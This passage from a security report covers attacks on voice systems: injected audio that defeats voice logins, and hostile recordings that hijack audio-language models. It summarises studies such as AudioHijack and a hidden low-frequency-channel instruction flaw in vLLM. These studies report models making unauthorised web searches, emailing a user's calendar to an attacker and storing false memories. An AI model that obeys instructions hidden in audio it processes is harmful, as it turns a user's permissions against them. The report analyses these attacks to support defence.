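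The most direct evidence is a flaw in FreeSWITCH. Bailey (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-116779* on 10 November 2026 that a single SIP chat message could make the switch run commands on its server, and that attackers were already using the flaw. Version 1.11.3 fixes it. Many businesses run FreeSWITCH inside another product without knowing it, so some will probably not upgrade soon. An attacker who controls the switch may be able to send its voice agent any audio and any caller's number.

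Encryption and certificates would not stop that attack, because the compromised switch would still have a valid certificate. They do protect against someone who has reached the network but hasn't taken over a machine that handles calls, so they are worth using on any link between two machines. To guard against a compromised machine, the operator has to limit what the agent will do based on a call alone. A bank, for example, could require the customer to approve each transfer in its app, which doesn't depend on the phone system.

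## Software posing as the microphone

Encryption can protect a call from a customer's phone to a bank's server, but it protects whatever the phone sends. A fraudster posing as a customer controls the phone and can choose what its software treats as microphone sound. This matters most for voice logins and remote identity checks, which depend on a live person being at the other end.

In a voice login, as Kamel and colleagues describe it, the system computes a set of numbers from several recordings of the customer's speech and stores it. At each login, it computes another set from the new speech and accepts the caller if the two sets are similar enough. In a remote identity check, someone opening an account typically films their face and identity document with their own phone or webcam, and may also speak to an employee by video.

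### How a device supplies false sound

A computer can have several microphones, so the operating system keeps a list of them and each application records from one. A virtual microphone, also called a virtual sound card, is a program that adds itself to the list. An application that uses it receives sound in the usual format, but the sound comes from another program, such as a media player. Many people use virtual microphones legitimately, to remove background noise from calls or mix music into a broadcast, so finding one on a customer's computer is weak evidence of fraud.

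An attacker can also alter the app, or use a technique called hooking to intercept its request for sound and return different audio. This is harder on a phone than on a computer. According to a first draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the attacker may have to work out how the app operates and root the phone, which removes the manufacturer's restrictions on its software. The attacker can instead run the app in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer.

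In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, Chris Allgrove of the testing company Ingenium Biometric Laboratories says that feeding in false data takes slightly more effort at first than holding a fake up to a sensor, but is much easier to do on a large scale. He mentions an online community with 45,000 users that shares instructions.

### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

The standards separate these attacks by where the false data enters. In a presentation attack, someone presents something to the capture device, here the microphone, to interfere with the biometric system. In an injection attack, someone replaces the data from the capture device before the system extracts the features it compares.

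Suppose a fraudster has a recording of a customer speaking the bank's login phrase. Playing it from a loudspeaker into a phone is a presentation attack, because the phone's microphone records the sound. Feeding the file through a virtual microphone instead is an injection attack.

The difference affects which defences work. A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the sensor. For voice, one method is to look for traces of a loudspeaker, but an injected file may contain none because it has never passed through one. Kévin Carta, who edited both standards discussed below, makes the same point about faces in *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025). He notes that good liveness checks easily detect a screen held up to a camera, and that injection avoids the need for a screen.

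A cloned voice on an ordinary phone call is a presentation attack if the fraudster plays it from a laptop into a handset, and an injection attack if a calling program on the laptop sends it as microphone sound. The second case counts as injection even though no microphone recording was replaced, because the ISO/IEC draft also includes any tool that the system wrongly treats as a real capture device. The bank receives ordinary telephone sound in both cases and may be unable to tell which attack took place.

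Both definitions also require a biometric system. Kamel and colleagues report that in 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred $25 million after a live video call with deepfakes of several executives. The employee recognised the executives by sight and hearing, without a biometric system, so this was not strictly a biometric attack, regardless of how the fakes entered the call. The definitions also exclude using a virtual microphone to give spoken instructions to an ordinary voice agent, although the software is the same.

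### The European specification

CEN, the European standards body, published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099) in November 2024. It defines the attacks, gives guidance on detecting them and sets out how a laboratory should test a product. The document is provisional and initially valid for three years. CEN planned to ask its members after two years whether to make it a full European standard.

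The European specification distinguishes the injection method, which is how false data enters the system (for example, through a virtual microphone), from the injection attack instrument, which is the false data itself, such as a cloned voice. The ISO/IEC draft, which builds on that specification, divides instruments into three groups: unmodified data such as an old recording, modified data such as synthesised speech in a customer's voice, and wholly artificial data.

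Software that detects virtual microphones can stop even a perfect voice clone without analysing the voice, but it fails if the attacker delivers the audio another way. Software that detects cloned speech works however the audio is delivered, but it may miss a genuine recording of the customer. The draft therefore recommends using both.

A common defence against old recordings is to ask the caller to read out a random code. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so the fraudster is unlikely to have a recording of the right one. But the fraudster can assemble any code from recordings of the ten digits, and a program that clones a voice live can speak whatever they type. The draft suggests using unusual challenges, such as invented words, and checking the speech for unnatural cuts. It also advises creating the challenge on the server, where the fraudster can't change it.

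### How the tests work

The draft sets these minimum requirements for its three test levels:

| Level | Kinds of false data | Injection methods | Time | Attacks that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Developer's self-assessment, or 2–3 days at a laboratory | Up to 19 points |
| Substantial | 10 | 2 | 25 person-days | Up to 39 points |
| High | 15 | 3 | 30 person-days | All practical attacks |

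At the basic level, nobody has to attempt an injection, and a statement that the product meets certain technical requirements is enough.

The laboratory measures how difficult an attack is by giving points for time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and similar factors, first for developing the attack and then for repeating it under real conditions. Someone with moderate skill might take most of a day to get a virtual microphone working against a website's voice login, then repeat the attack within an hour. Development would score 1 point for time and 2 for skill, and repetition would score 0 and 2, for a total of 5. An expert who needs three weeks to alter a phone app and a few hours to repeat the attack would score 6 and 5 for development and 3 and 4 for repetition, for a total of 18. Both totals assume that the attacker needs only public information and ordinary equipment, and that nobody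 supervises the login.

Obtaining the victim's voice adds no points in either phase, because the draft classes voice recordings as easy to get. Iris images that require special equipment and the victim's cooperation can add 8 points in each phase. Other things being equal, attacks on voice systems therefore tend to score low, and a product has to withstand low-scoring attacks at every level.

An attack that scores above the level being tested does not count against the product, so a product can pass at the substantial level even if the laboratory broke into it with a 45-point attack. The laboratory also measures how often the product rejects honest users, because a product could stop every attack by rejecting everyone. The draft suggests that a rejection rate above 15% could rule out a pass.

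CEN/TS 18099 excludes several things:

- presentation attacks, which the ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover
- attacks elsewhere in the system, such as changing a stored voiceprint or overriding the final decision
- the quality of cryptographic components, such as the protected chips that hold a phone's keys
- false data that the system rejects only because its quality is poor.

The third exclusion matters most for defences against injection methods. According to the ISO/IEC draft, an application can't be sure that its data came from the real sensor, so these defences usually depend on cryptography. A laboratory could pass a product without examining how well the developer had implemented that cryptography.

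### The international standard and voice

ISO/IEC 25456, the planned international version, is unfinished. Comments on the first working draft closed in June 2025, and ISO/IEC still listed the project at that stage in mid-2026. The original plan, in ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), ends in July 2027. Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (June 2026) also gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. Allgrove estimated in February 2026 that the standard would need almost two more years, which points to early 2028. This seems more realistic, because the draft still has to go through further rounds of comments and voting.

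Carta lists voice recognition among the targets but describes faces as the main one for now. The draft's examples include virtual microphones, spliced recordings and live synthetic speech, but most involve cameras.

In practice, almost all testing seems to involve faces. The testing company iBeta gives virtual webcams, emulators and altered Android camera software as examples for its substantial and high levels. Persona (2026), an identity-checking company, announced in November that its Android software had passed at the high level, in a test it said covered deepfakes and other injected media. There appears to be no published result for a voice login.

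A laboratory could adapt the tests to a voice login inside a phone app fairly easily, because the app can inspect the phone in the same way. Adapting them to a login by ordinary phone call would be much harder. The bank has no software on the caller's phone, so it can't look for a virtual microphone or an altered app, and most defences against injection methods are unavailable. It has to rely on analysing the sound after the telephone codec has discarded some of the detail.

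### What the US guidelines require

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) avoid this problem by forbidding voice comparison for logins. They are written for US government services, so a private bank may still use it. NIST gives no voice-specific reason alongside the rule, but its general concerns about biometrics apply strongly to voice. Biometric features aren't secret, other people can often obtain them without consent, and the usual accuracy figures don't account for deliberate impersonation. Even the biometrics NIST allows must be used together with something the person has, such as a phone or security key.

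For those other biometrics, NIST prefers comparison on the user's device. If a central server makes the comparison, it must authenticate the sensor or the device before capturing anything and receive the data over a protected connection.

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* obliges providers of remote identity checks to take technical steps to confirm that the data comes from a genuine sensor, such as detecting virtual cameras, emulators and jailbroken phones. Providers that capture biometrics remotely must also use liveness checks that accept fewer than 7% of impostor presentations in testing. NIST acknowledges that such checks make injection harder but can't stop every case. The examples are again visual, so a provider that checks only for virtual cameras could overlook a virtual microphone in the same video call.

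### App and device attestation

NIST recommends, but doesn't require, that providers of identity checks authenticate the sensor or use device attestation. An attestation is a signed statement about a device, which can cover its manufacturer, the condition of its software and the characteristics of its sensors. Typically, a bank's server sends the customer's phone a fresh random number, and a protected chip in the phone signs that number together with a report on the device. The server checks the signature and can refuse a rooted phone or an emulator. App attestation works similarly and shows that the request came from an unaltered copy of the bank's app.

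This closes off most of the easy injection methods on phones, but it doesn't verify the sound. A fraudster can hold a loudspeaker up to the phone, or could plug in a device that identifies itself as a USB microphone and plays a file. Attestation wouldn't detect either attack, because every program on the phone would be genuine. The ISO/IEC draft lists the video equivalents of the USB device, external capture cards and hardware virtual cameras, as injection methods.

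Attestation can also miss a phone that an attacker has taken over through an unknown flaw. Many attestations describe the software the phone loaded at startup, and an attack like Project Zero's on the Pixel 9 happens later. Honest customers who have installed a different operating system may fail the check, and it can't be done over an ordinary phone call.

### Comparing speech with throat movement

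One way to check the sound itself is to measure the speaker's body at the same time. *VoxAnchor* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined a microphone with a small radar that measures throat vibrations without contact. The radar sends out radio waves at 77 GHz, which have a wavelength of about 3.9 mm. If the throat moves 0.01 mm towards the radar, the wave's round trip shortens by 0.02 mm, about half a percent of a wavelength, so the wave returns slightly earlier. The software reconstructs the vibration by tracking these changes in timing.

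It then divides the sound and the vibration into 300-millisecond segments, each about the length of a word. A neural network turns each segment into a set of numbers. The team trained the network so that sound and vibration from the same speech gave similar numbers and mismatched pairs gave different ones. A low similarity score therefore suggests that the sound did not come from the person in front of the radar.

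The team recorded 21 volunteers reading set texts in English and Chinese, 25 cm from the equipment. Any threshold for the score will accept some fakes and reject some genuine speech. The team reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where those two proportions are the same. It was 1.7% when genuine pairs were tested against randomly mismatched ones. At that threshold, a service with 10,000 genuine logins a day would wrongly reject about 170 of them.

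VoxAnchor's advantage over other detectors was largest on edits made from genuine speech. When one word was replaced with another spoken by the same person, its error rate was 4.7%, compared with 32.7% for the best detector that used only sound and 18.7% for one that compared sound with lip movements. This makes sense because a spliced recording of a real voice contains little for a detector of synthetic speech to find. In tests with a loudspeaker, VoxAnchor accepted fewer than 5% of replayed recordings and almost no synthetic speech.

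The results depend heavily on the speaker's position. The error rate stayed below 5% within 50 cm but exceeded 30% at one metre, and it reached 40.8% when the speaker was 60 degrees to one side. Loud background noise raised the error rate to 17.3%, and vigorous arm movements raised it to 22.8%. The volunteers read the same few texts for training and testing, which may have made the task easier, although performance remained stable for speakers who were not in the training data.

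Han and colleagues did not test a purely digital injection, such as a file sent through a virtual microphone. They argue that it would be easy to detect because the radar would find no moving throat. That is convincing if nobody is speaking, but a fraudster could speak the right words in front of the radar while a program changed their voice into the customer's. The throat movements would then match the words and their timing. VoxAnchor checks what someone said rather than who said it, so it might accept this attack, which the experiments did not include.

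The researchers also exclude an attacker who replaces both the sound and the radar data with a matching pair, such as an earlier recording of both. They assume the attacker can't reach the radar or the software that processes its data. This is reasonable for an oral examination on the university's own equipment, but much less so for a login from the fraudster's own phone, where someone who can replace the microphone's data may be able to replace the radar's too.

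Attestation could make that harder by showing that nobody had altered the phone's software, and VoxAnchor could catch the loudspeaker that attestation misses. The two therefore complement each other, though some attacks could still get past both:

| Attack | App and device attestation | VoxAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Recording played from a loudspeaker | Misses it | Usually catches it |
| Recording sent through a virtual microphone on a rooted phone | Should catch it | Should catch it, but untested |
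| Recording sent from a false USB microphone | May miss it | Should catch it, but untested |
| Fraudster speaking through a voice changer in a false USB microphone | May miss it | May miss it |
| Matching sound and radar data, inserted by altered software | Should catch it | Misses it |

For now, only attestation is practical for most services. Han and colleagues note that consumer devices don't yet support this kind of radar sensing for speech, although a few phones have included suitable radio hardware. A bank that wants to keep its voice login could follow NIST's rule for other biometrics by also requiring something the customer has, such as a registered phone, so that a convincing voice alone would not open the account.

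## Harmful audio sent by authorised users

A company can confirm that the person using its assistant is an employee, but that check doesn't show who made the recordings the employee uploads. If a stranger made one and the model follows an instruction in it, the stranger gets some use of the employee's account without logging in.

This is the main argument against relying on access control:

1. Users upload recordings that other people made.
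2. The system correctly accepts these uploads, because the users have permission to make them.
3. The model may treat something in a recording as an instruction.
4. A stranger's recording can therefore act with the user's permissions.

### Testing the argument

Users do upload other people's recordings. Besides voicemails, Chen and colleagues mention online videos, music clips and meetings, where tools such as ChatGPT's Record Mode record every participant's voice. The argument is much weaker when someone dictates a letter, because the speaker and the user are the same person.

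It is also hard to fault the system for accepting the upload, since an assistant that summarises voicemails would be useless if the company forbade staff to upload outsiders' recordings. A better objection is that the employee's permission was too broad for the task. The assistant only needs to read one file and write a summary, but it may have access to every tool the employee can use. On this view, access control is still the right approach, but the operator should have applied it to the task instead of the person. This objection seems fair and is a good reason to limit the assistant's tools.

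Developers deliberately train models to act on speech, which supports the premise about instructions. That premise is the most open to doubt, because a model that always treated recordings as material to work on would be safe from spoken commands. *Voxtral* (2025) describes two groups of training examples for Mistral AI's audio-language models. In one, the model receives a recording and a typed question about it. In the other, it receives only audio and responds to that directly. To make examples of the second kind, the developers converted typed requests into synthetic speech, including requests that call tools. *LLaSO* (2025), a framework for training similar models, includes the prompt "If it contains a command, follow it."

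So the same model learns to treat speech as content to process in some situations and as a request in others. A typed question helps it distinguish the two. If the employee asks for the summary aloud, the request and the voicemail are both speech, and the model has to infer from context which one to follow.

*Piggybacking on Perception* reports how often models follow a second voice mixed into recordings of a user's spoken request. The researchers tested 11 models with simulated tools and disguised the second voice in ten ways, none of which required access to a model's inner workings. Gemini 3 Pro followed the second voice 69% of the time on average, and the average for all 11 models was 49%. Whispered instructions worked only 6% of the time, but instructions in a foreign language, which a user might hear without understanding, worked 72% of the time.

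Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average, at 27%. But it completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its apparent resistance may mostly reflect a poor ability to follow spoken instructions in general.

A much larger test with text found far lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions in material that AI agents would read. They made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, even though the attackers could see the whole conversation. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and the attack met certain conditions for staying hidden. This test was stricter than the one with overlapping voices,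 so the difference in rates doesn't show that audio is 15 times as dangerous as text.

The competition does show that the premise is a matter of odds, which vary a lot between models. Low odds may still be good enough for an attacker who can leave many voicemails. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Transcribing the voicemail first doesn't remove the problem, because the text model still receives the stranger's words. In *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, the software developer Willison described an early example from 2023. Someone had added an instruction to the end of a video's transcript, and it worked on a ChatGPT plugin that summarised videos.

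### AudioHijack

A person who checks a voicemail before uploading it would probably notice a spoken command, but AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, does not need one. *Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, which the security writer Schneier published in July 2023, had already drawn attention to a paper that hid instructions in images and sounds. That paper offered only proof-of-concept examples, and according to Chen and colleagues, its changes to the sound were easy to notice.

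AudioHijack assumes that the attacker can alter the recording but can't see or change the user's request. The attacker computes a change to the recording that makes the model begin its answer with words the attacker chose, such as a statement that it will now search the web. A language model generates each part of its answer based on what it has already written, so after such an opening it tends to call the search tool as if the user had asked for the search.

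This means the attack also works on models that don't follow spoken instructions. Training a model to ignore commands in recordings would help against the overlapping voices in *Piggybacking on Perception*, but might do little against AudioHijack.

Because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, the recording has to work with many different requests. The team prepared each recording with 100 sample requests and tested it with 100 others. They also favoured changes that drew the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. On Voxtral-Mini, recordings prepared for a single request worked with other requests 18 to 65% of the time, while those prepared for many worked more than 77% of the time. Even with only 20 sample requests, the rate stayed above 64%.

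The team tested 13 public models and six kinds of misbehaviour:

- telling the user that the recording is empty or that the model can't hear it
- refusing an ordinary request
- stating something false as fact
- giving the user a malicious link
- taking on a different persona
- using a tool without the user's permission.

Average success on unseen requests ranged from 79% to 96%, but both extremes come from tool misuse, which the team could test on only three models. For the other five kinds of misbehaviour, the averages across all 13 models were between 84% and 94%. SpeechGPT was the only model on which the attacks mostly failed, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It converts sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 units, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to influence it but presumably also discards a lot of detail that a better model would use.

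On the three models with tools, unauthorised web searches succeeded 91 to 100% of the time and downloads 78 to 100%. A two-step attack, in which the model read the user's calendar and emailed the entries to the attacker, worked 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The altered part of a recording can be short. In one experiment, changing only 15 seconds made the attack succeed 97% of the time on one-minute clips and 58% on ten-minute clips. Changing 30 seconds raised success on the ten-minute clips to 89%. The experiment used only the smallest model and had the simple goal of making it reply that it heard nothing, so it doesn't show that stealing a calendar through a long meeting recording would be as easy. Preparing a clip took between half an hour and two hours on two data-centre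 graphics processors, a small expense for an attacker with a valuable target.

The 13 models date from 2023 to 2025, and several have successors. The results are strong evidence of a general weakness in that generation, but they are a less reliable guide to how often the attack would work on current models.

### Why a listener might not notice

Most perturbations add something like a faint hiss. AudioHijack instead changes how the recording echoes. Each fifth of a second gets a slightly different echo, and the optimisation keeps these close to the echo of a real room. A listener will probably think the speaker was in a room with hard walls. The word "inaudible" in the title of CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* is therefore slightly misleading, since a person can hear the change but has no reason to suspect it.

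AudioHijack's signal-to-noise ratio was about 29 to 30 dB, compared with 10 to 27 dB for ordinary added noise, depending on the method. However, the team measured it against a copy of the recording that already had a natural echo, so the figure leaves out the echo, and the difference from the clean original would be larger.

The experiments also involved no human listeners, so the claim that people wouldn't notice rests on calculated measures of sound quality and on samples the team published. The claim is plausible for a voicemail, where nobody has the original for comparison, but a sound engineer checking a studio recording might well notice the echo.

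### The commercial agents

The team then tried AudioHijack on one voice agent from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. For each kind of misbehaviour, they sent the commercial services 50 recordings that had already succeeded on a public model. The table gives the percentage that worked again.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
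| Says it can't hear the recording | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses a request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| States something false | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Gives a malicious link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Takes on a persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The team started with recordings that had worked in a trial run, so these figures would be lower for recordings chosen without one. A real attacker could do the same trial run, though, so the selection is realistic. A more important limit is that the researchers defined the tools themselves and reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces. They did not take over a finished product connected to a real customer's mailbox.

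The results also depend on access to the model or a closely related one. For the first two agents, the attackers had a public version of the same model. Voxtral-Small has a different and much larger language model than the public Voxtral-Mini, but it uses the same audio encoder, and 41% of the tool attacks still worked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recordings transfer poorly between unrelated model families. A company whose provider has never published a related model is therefore much safer from this attack, though not from the overlapping voices that worked on Gemini.

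The team reported the flaws to both companies and sent them examples. According to Futurism's *The Quiet Place*, Mistral did not answer questions from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft issued a statement that Futurism thought should make people hesitate before giving the company's voice models access to important information. Neither company appears to have announced a fix for the attack.

### Defences that the team tried

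No defence existed for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several from work on text and speech recognition:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warn the model in its prompt and show it examples of attacks | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six misbehaviours |
| Ask the model whether its answer matches the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary answers |
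| Hide part of the audio and see how much the model's predictions change | Equal error rate of 21 to 36% |
| Distort the audio, as WaveGuard does, and see how much the predictions change | Little better than guessing |
| Examine the model's attention | Caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct |

Asking the model to check itself failed. It detected openly malicious answers more often than refusals, which it almost never identified as attacks because a refusal looks like something the model might have produced without an attack.

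False alarms make the self-check even less useful. If a service received 10,000 recordings and 10 were hostile, the check would catch about three of the hostile ones and flag about 400 ordinary ones.

The attention test did much better because AudioHijack works by drawing attention to the recording and away from the user's request. But the 98% figure depends on the share of hostile recordings in the test. If half of them were hostile, the test wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the ordinary ones. Among the same 10,000 recordings, it would catch nine of the ten attacks and raise about 190 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the service only asks for confirmation, but would be a nuisance if it rejected every flagged file.

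An attacker can also adapt to the test. When the team optimised the attacks to draw less attention, the test caught 69% of them, down from 93%, while their success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. The test also needs access to the model's internal weights during each answer. A company that rents its model from a provider can't normally see these, so the provider would have to run the test.

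### Sound that the listener never hears

Hiding something from a listener can be much easier than this. An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-34760, a flaw in how vLLM mixed channels, without access to the model or any optimisation. vLLM's *Downmix Implementation Differences as Attack Vectors Against Audio AI Models* (2026) explains that vLLM used the librosa library, which averaged all the channels of a recording with equal weight. The international surround-sound standard ITU-R BS.775-4 gives the channels different weights.

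The difference matters most for the low-frequency effects channel. A common surround format has six channels: left, right, centre, two for the rear speakers, and one for low-frequency effects such as explosions in films. Many players leave out this last channel when the listener has only ordinary speakers or headphones. But in an uncompressed file, it can hold any sound, including speech.

Suppose a six-channel file has ordinary speech at a level of 0.1 in both the left and right channels, something else at 0.9 in the low-frequency channel, and silence in the other three. After averaging, the levels are

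ordinary speech: (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.033

hidden content: 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15.

The hidden content is 4.5 times as large, which gives it about 20 times the power. In decibels, that is

10 × log₁₀(4.5²) ≈ 13 dB.

The listener hears only the speech, but in the model's input the hidden content is 13 dB stronger than the speech. If the hidden content is a spoken instruction, the employee who checked the voicemail could not have noticed it. The attack still works only if the model follows the instruction, so its chance of success is that of an ordinary spoken command rather than that of AudioHijack.

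The mismatch between what people hear and what a model receives can also hide speech from the model. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34760* (2026) describes it partly as a way around content moderation. An attacker can put forbidden speech in the front channels and interference in the low-frequency channel, so that people hear the speech clearly while the moderation model receives mostly interference.

OSV's *CVE-2026-34760* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10 and lists versions from 0.5.5 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 as affected. The score is based on an attacker who already has some access to the server and needs no one else's help. In the voicemail case, the stranger has no access until the employee unknowingly provides it.

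A public demonstration, *R5/R6*, uses the same kind of mismatch. A listener playing the file in Chrome hears a defendant refuse to admit guilt, while Gemini transcribes a guilty plea. The developers reproduced this in Chrome on one model of MacBook and tested the browser side in Firefox and Edge on a Windows laptop, using built-in speakers on both. They warn that the result depends on the computer, operating system, browser version and whether the listener uses headphones, and may fail elsewhere. The demonstration shows that the mismatch exists outside vLLM, but an attacker can't rely on it without knowing how the victim will listen.

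The official fix may not have solved the problem. According to vLLM's advisory, version 0.18.0 fixed the flaw by removing librosa. But librosa was only one place where the averaging happened, and vLLM's own setting for single-channel sound was already a plain average. The code in both the stable release and the development version still averages all channels with equal weight when it loads a file. This conclusion comes from reading the code, and nobody seems to have published a test. An operator who upgraded because of the advisory should test a six-channel file before assuming that the server is safe.

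Judging by the arithmetic, mixing channels as players do would almost certainly remove the hidden low-frequency content. It can't remove every mismatch, because players differ. vLLM's option to keep only the first channel would also remove the hidden content, but the model would then not receive speech in the other channels.

For speech, an operator can simply reject files with more than two channels, since voicemails and dictation almost never have more. If people review recordings before the model processes them, the server can first mix each recording to a single channel and give reviewers that version, so that they hear the same sound the model receives, whatever mixing rule the software uses. Neither step would reveal an AudioHijack recording, because that attack relies on people and models interpreting the same sound differently.

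### Treating the recording as data

The most direct response to a stranger's recording is to make the model treat it only as material to process, not as instructions. A prompt can easily tell the model to do this, but the evidence that it works is weak. Such prompting barely reduced AudioHijack's success, and *Piggybacking on Perception* found that two prompt-based defences gave only limited protection against overlapping voices.

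Training may work better than prompting. A special marker switches the Voxtral models into a transcription mode, so they don't need a typed instruction to write down only the words. The developers added this mode for transcription, not security, and the paper gives no results against hostile recordings. In the text competition, a model's developer and training methods affected its resistance more than its general ability did. This suggests that developers can train models to resist planted instructions, but the best model still failed 0.5% of the time, and it was reading text rather than listening to audio.

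The operator can also make the separation stricter outside the model. For example, a model without tools could process the voicemail and fill in a short form with the caller's name, phone number and a reason for calling chosen from a fixed list. A second model with tools would see only the form. A hijacked first model could still enter a false phone number, but it would have little room to pass on an instruction. None of these studies tested this design with audio, and it suits routine tasks much better than open-ended questions about a long meeting.

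### Limiting tools

The operator can limit what a hijacked model is able to do by withdrawing sensitive tools, such as email, whenever a conversation contains a recording from outside the company. The tools can stay off for as long as the recording, or anything the model wrote about it, remains in the conversation. The application has to enforce this rule, because an attacker can try to influence the model's own judgment of whether a recording is trustworthy.

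Google has used a rule of this kind in Gemini. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory* describes measures that stop the chatbot from using Google Workspace and other sensitive tools while it processes untrusted data, such as incoming emails. The researcher Johann Rehberger got past them and planted false reminders in the chatbot's long-term memory, which affected all later sessions. His attack used text, but audio carries the same risk, because an instruction saved from a recording may take effect in a later conversation, when no outside recording is present and all the tools are available. An operator who limits tools should therefore also stop the model from saving memories while untrusted audio is present.

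This measure is sound in principle, but no published study has measured how well it works for audio. It also addresses only one of the six misbehaviours in the AudioHijack experiments. A model without tools can still give the employee a false summary or a malicious link. The application can remove links from summaries, but it has no comparable way to remove false statements.

A strict rule would considerably inconvenience users by blocking reasonable requests, such as an employee's "summarise this message and put the appointment in my calendar." As a compromise, the operator could sort tools by the harm they could do. It might allow private calendar entries, which are easy to undo, but require approval for emails, downloads and payments.

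### Asking the user first

Some direct experimental evidence supports requiring user approval. The two-step attack succeeded 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two models. Most of that gap seems to come from Voxtral-Mini sometimes asking before it sent an email, though this safeguard failed more often than it worked. The model rarely asked before web searches and downloads, where the attack succeeded at least 89% of the time. An approval rule in the application should do better because the model can't skip it, but Chen and colleagues did not test one or measure how often users would refuse.

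Users also need to know what they are confirming. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes how researchers bypassed a safeguard in Google's voice assistant by getting the user to confirm something without hearing what it was. A useful confirmation therefore has to come from the application, appear on a screen, and show the actual recipient and content of an email. If the model writes the confirmation question, an attacker who has hijacked the model can make it describe a harmless action and perform a different one.

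Frequent questions also annoy people, who may start approving them without reading. The false alarms reported in *Piggybacking on Perception* suggest how often such questions might appear. Its filter separates overlapping voices, compares the speakers and flags a second voice that seems to be saying something meaningful. It cut the success rate of foreign-language instructions from 72% to 29%. It also wrongly flagged ordinary requests: no more than 1.5% in a park or on a bus, 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. If every alarm triggered a question, people in a meeting would have to confirm about a third of their requests.

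The filter would also help little with an uploaded voicemail. If the employee types the request, the recording contains only the stranger's voice, so the filter has no other voice to compare it with. Asking only before consequential actions avoids this problem, because the number of questions then depends on what the assistant is about to do, not on how many people are talking.

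## Deciding who may send audio

Access controls determine who can send audio to an assistant, while restricting its tools limits what a hostile recording can do after it arrives. Access controls would have kept outsiders off the open Riva servers, and they give the operator an account to suspend when something goes wrong. They can't stop a customer from unknowingly uploading a stranger's malicious voicemail.

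Suppose an insurance company's call centre receives audio by three routes. Customers upload recordings about their claims through an app. Phone calls reach a voice agent through Twilio. A partner firm answers the phones at night and sends its recordings in one batch for transcription. Each route needs different controls because the company knows its partner well, its customers only slightly, and its callers hardly at all.

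### API keys and session tokens

An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request. The server looks up the key and treats the request as coming from the key's owner. This stops anyone without a key, but the server can't tell which person is using the program, and anyone who copies the key can use it too.

Developers sometimes put the key where outsiders can read it. If the call centre put its speech model key in its app, a customer could extract the key. xAI, which also sells voice models, warns developers never to put a key in code that runs in a browser or phone app.

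The usual alternative is a short-lived token. Once the customer has logged in, the call centre's server uses its key to obtain a token from the model provider, and the app uses the token to open a voice session. According to OpenAI's *Create client secret*, these tokens last 10 minutes by default, and developers can set any lifetime from 10 seconds to two hours. One token can open several sessions before it expires, and those sessions may continue afterwards.

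OpenAI also lets the server attach settings to the token, such as the model's instructions, but the client can override them. A customer who altered the app could replace an instruction to discuss only insurance claims, then use the model for anything at the company's expense. The company's server therefore has to make the important checks itself, for example before it acts on model output that would change a claim.

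A token also doesn't help much if the server gives one to anybody who asks. ElevenLabs' *Agent authentication*, a guide from a company that sells voice agents, points out that the company's temporary links verify only that a request came from an authorised source. Developers who want to restrict an agent to particular users have to check each user's login before requesting a link.

ElevenLabs offers a simpler option, a list of up to ten websites that may connect to an agent. This stops other websites from embedding the agent. It is weak protection against a determined attacker, who can connect using a program other than a browser and give a false website address.

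Microsoft describes a safer arrangement for browsers, in which the company's server relays the messages that set up the session. The browser never receives the token, so the customer can't copy it, but the server has to take part in starting every session.

### Mutual TLS for the partner

In mutual TLS, the client presents a certificate too. Its private key never crosses the network, so someone who obtains a log of the requests can't copy it, as they might an API key. *REST Security*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, suggests client certificates for highly privileged services. They suit the partner, which has a few servers and staff to look after them, but would be impractical for customers, who would each need a certificate on their phone.

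The call centre's server also has to check whose certificate it has received. If it accepts any valid certificate from a public authority, a stranger who has one can connect. It should accept only the partner's certificate, or certificates that the call centre issued itself.

Operators can also mistake ordinary TLS for mutual TLS, as Riva's settings encouraged them to do. They can make the same mistake with phone systems that connect to Twilio over SIP. Twilio's *SIP Security Best Practices* explains that Twilio doesn't validate the other side's certificate, so TLS encrypts the signalling but doesn't authenticate the phone system. Twilio recommends a list of permitted network addresses together with a username and password. The list alone is not enough if calls arrive through a carrier that serves many companies, because any of its customers can send calls from the same addresses.

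### A gateway in front of private services

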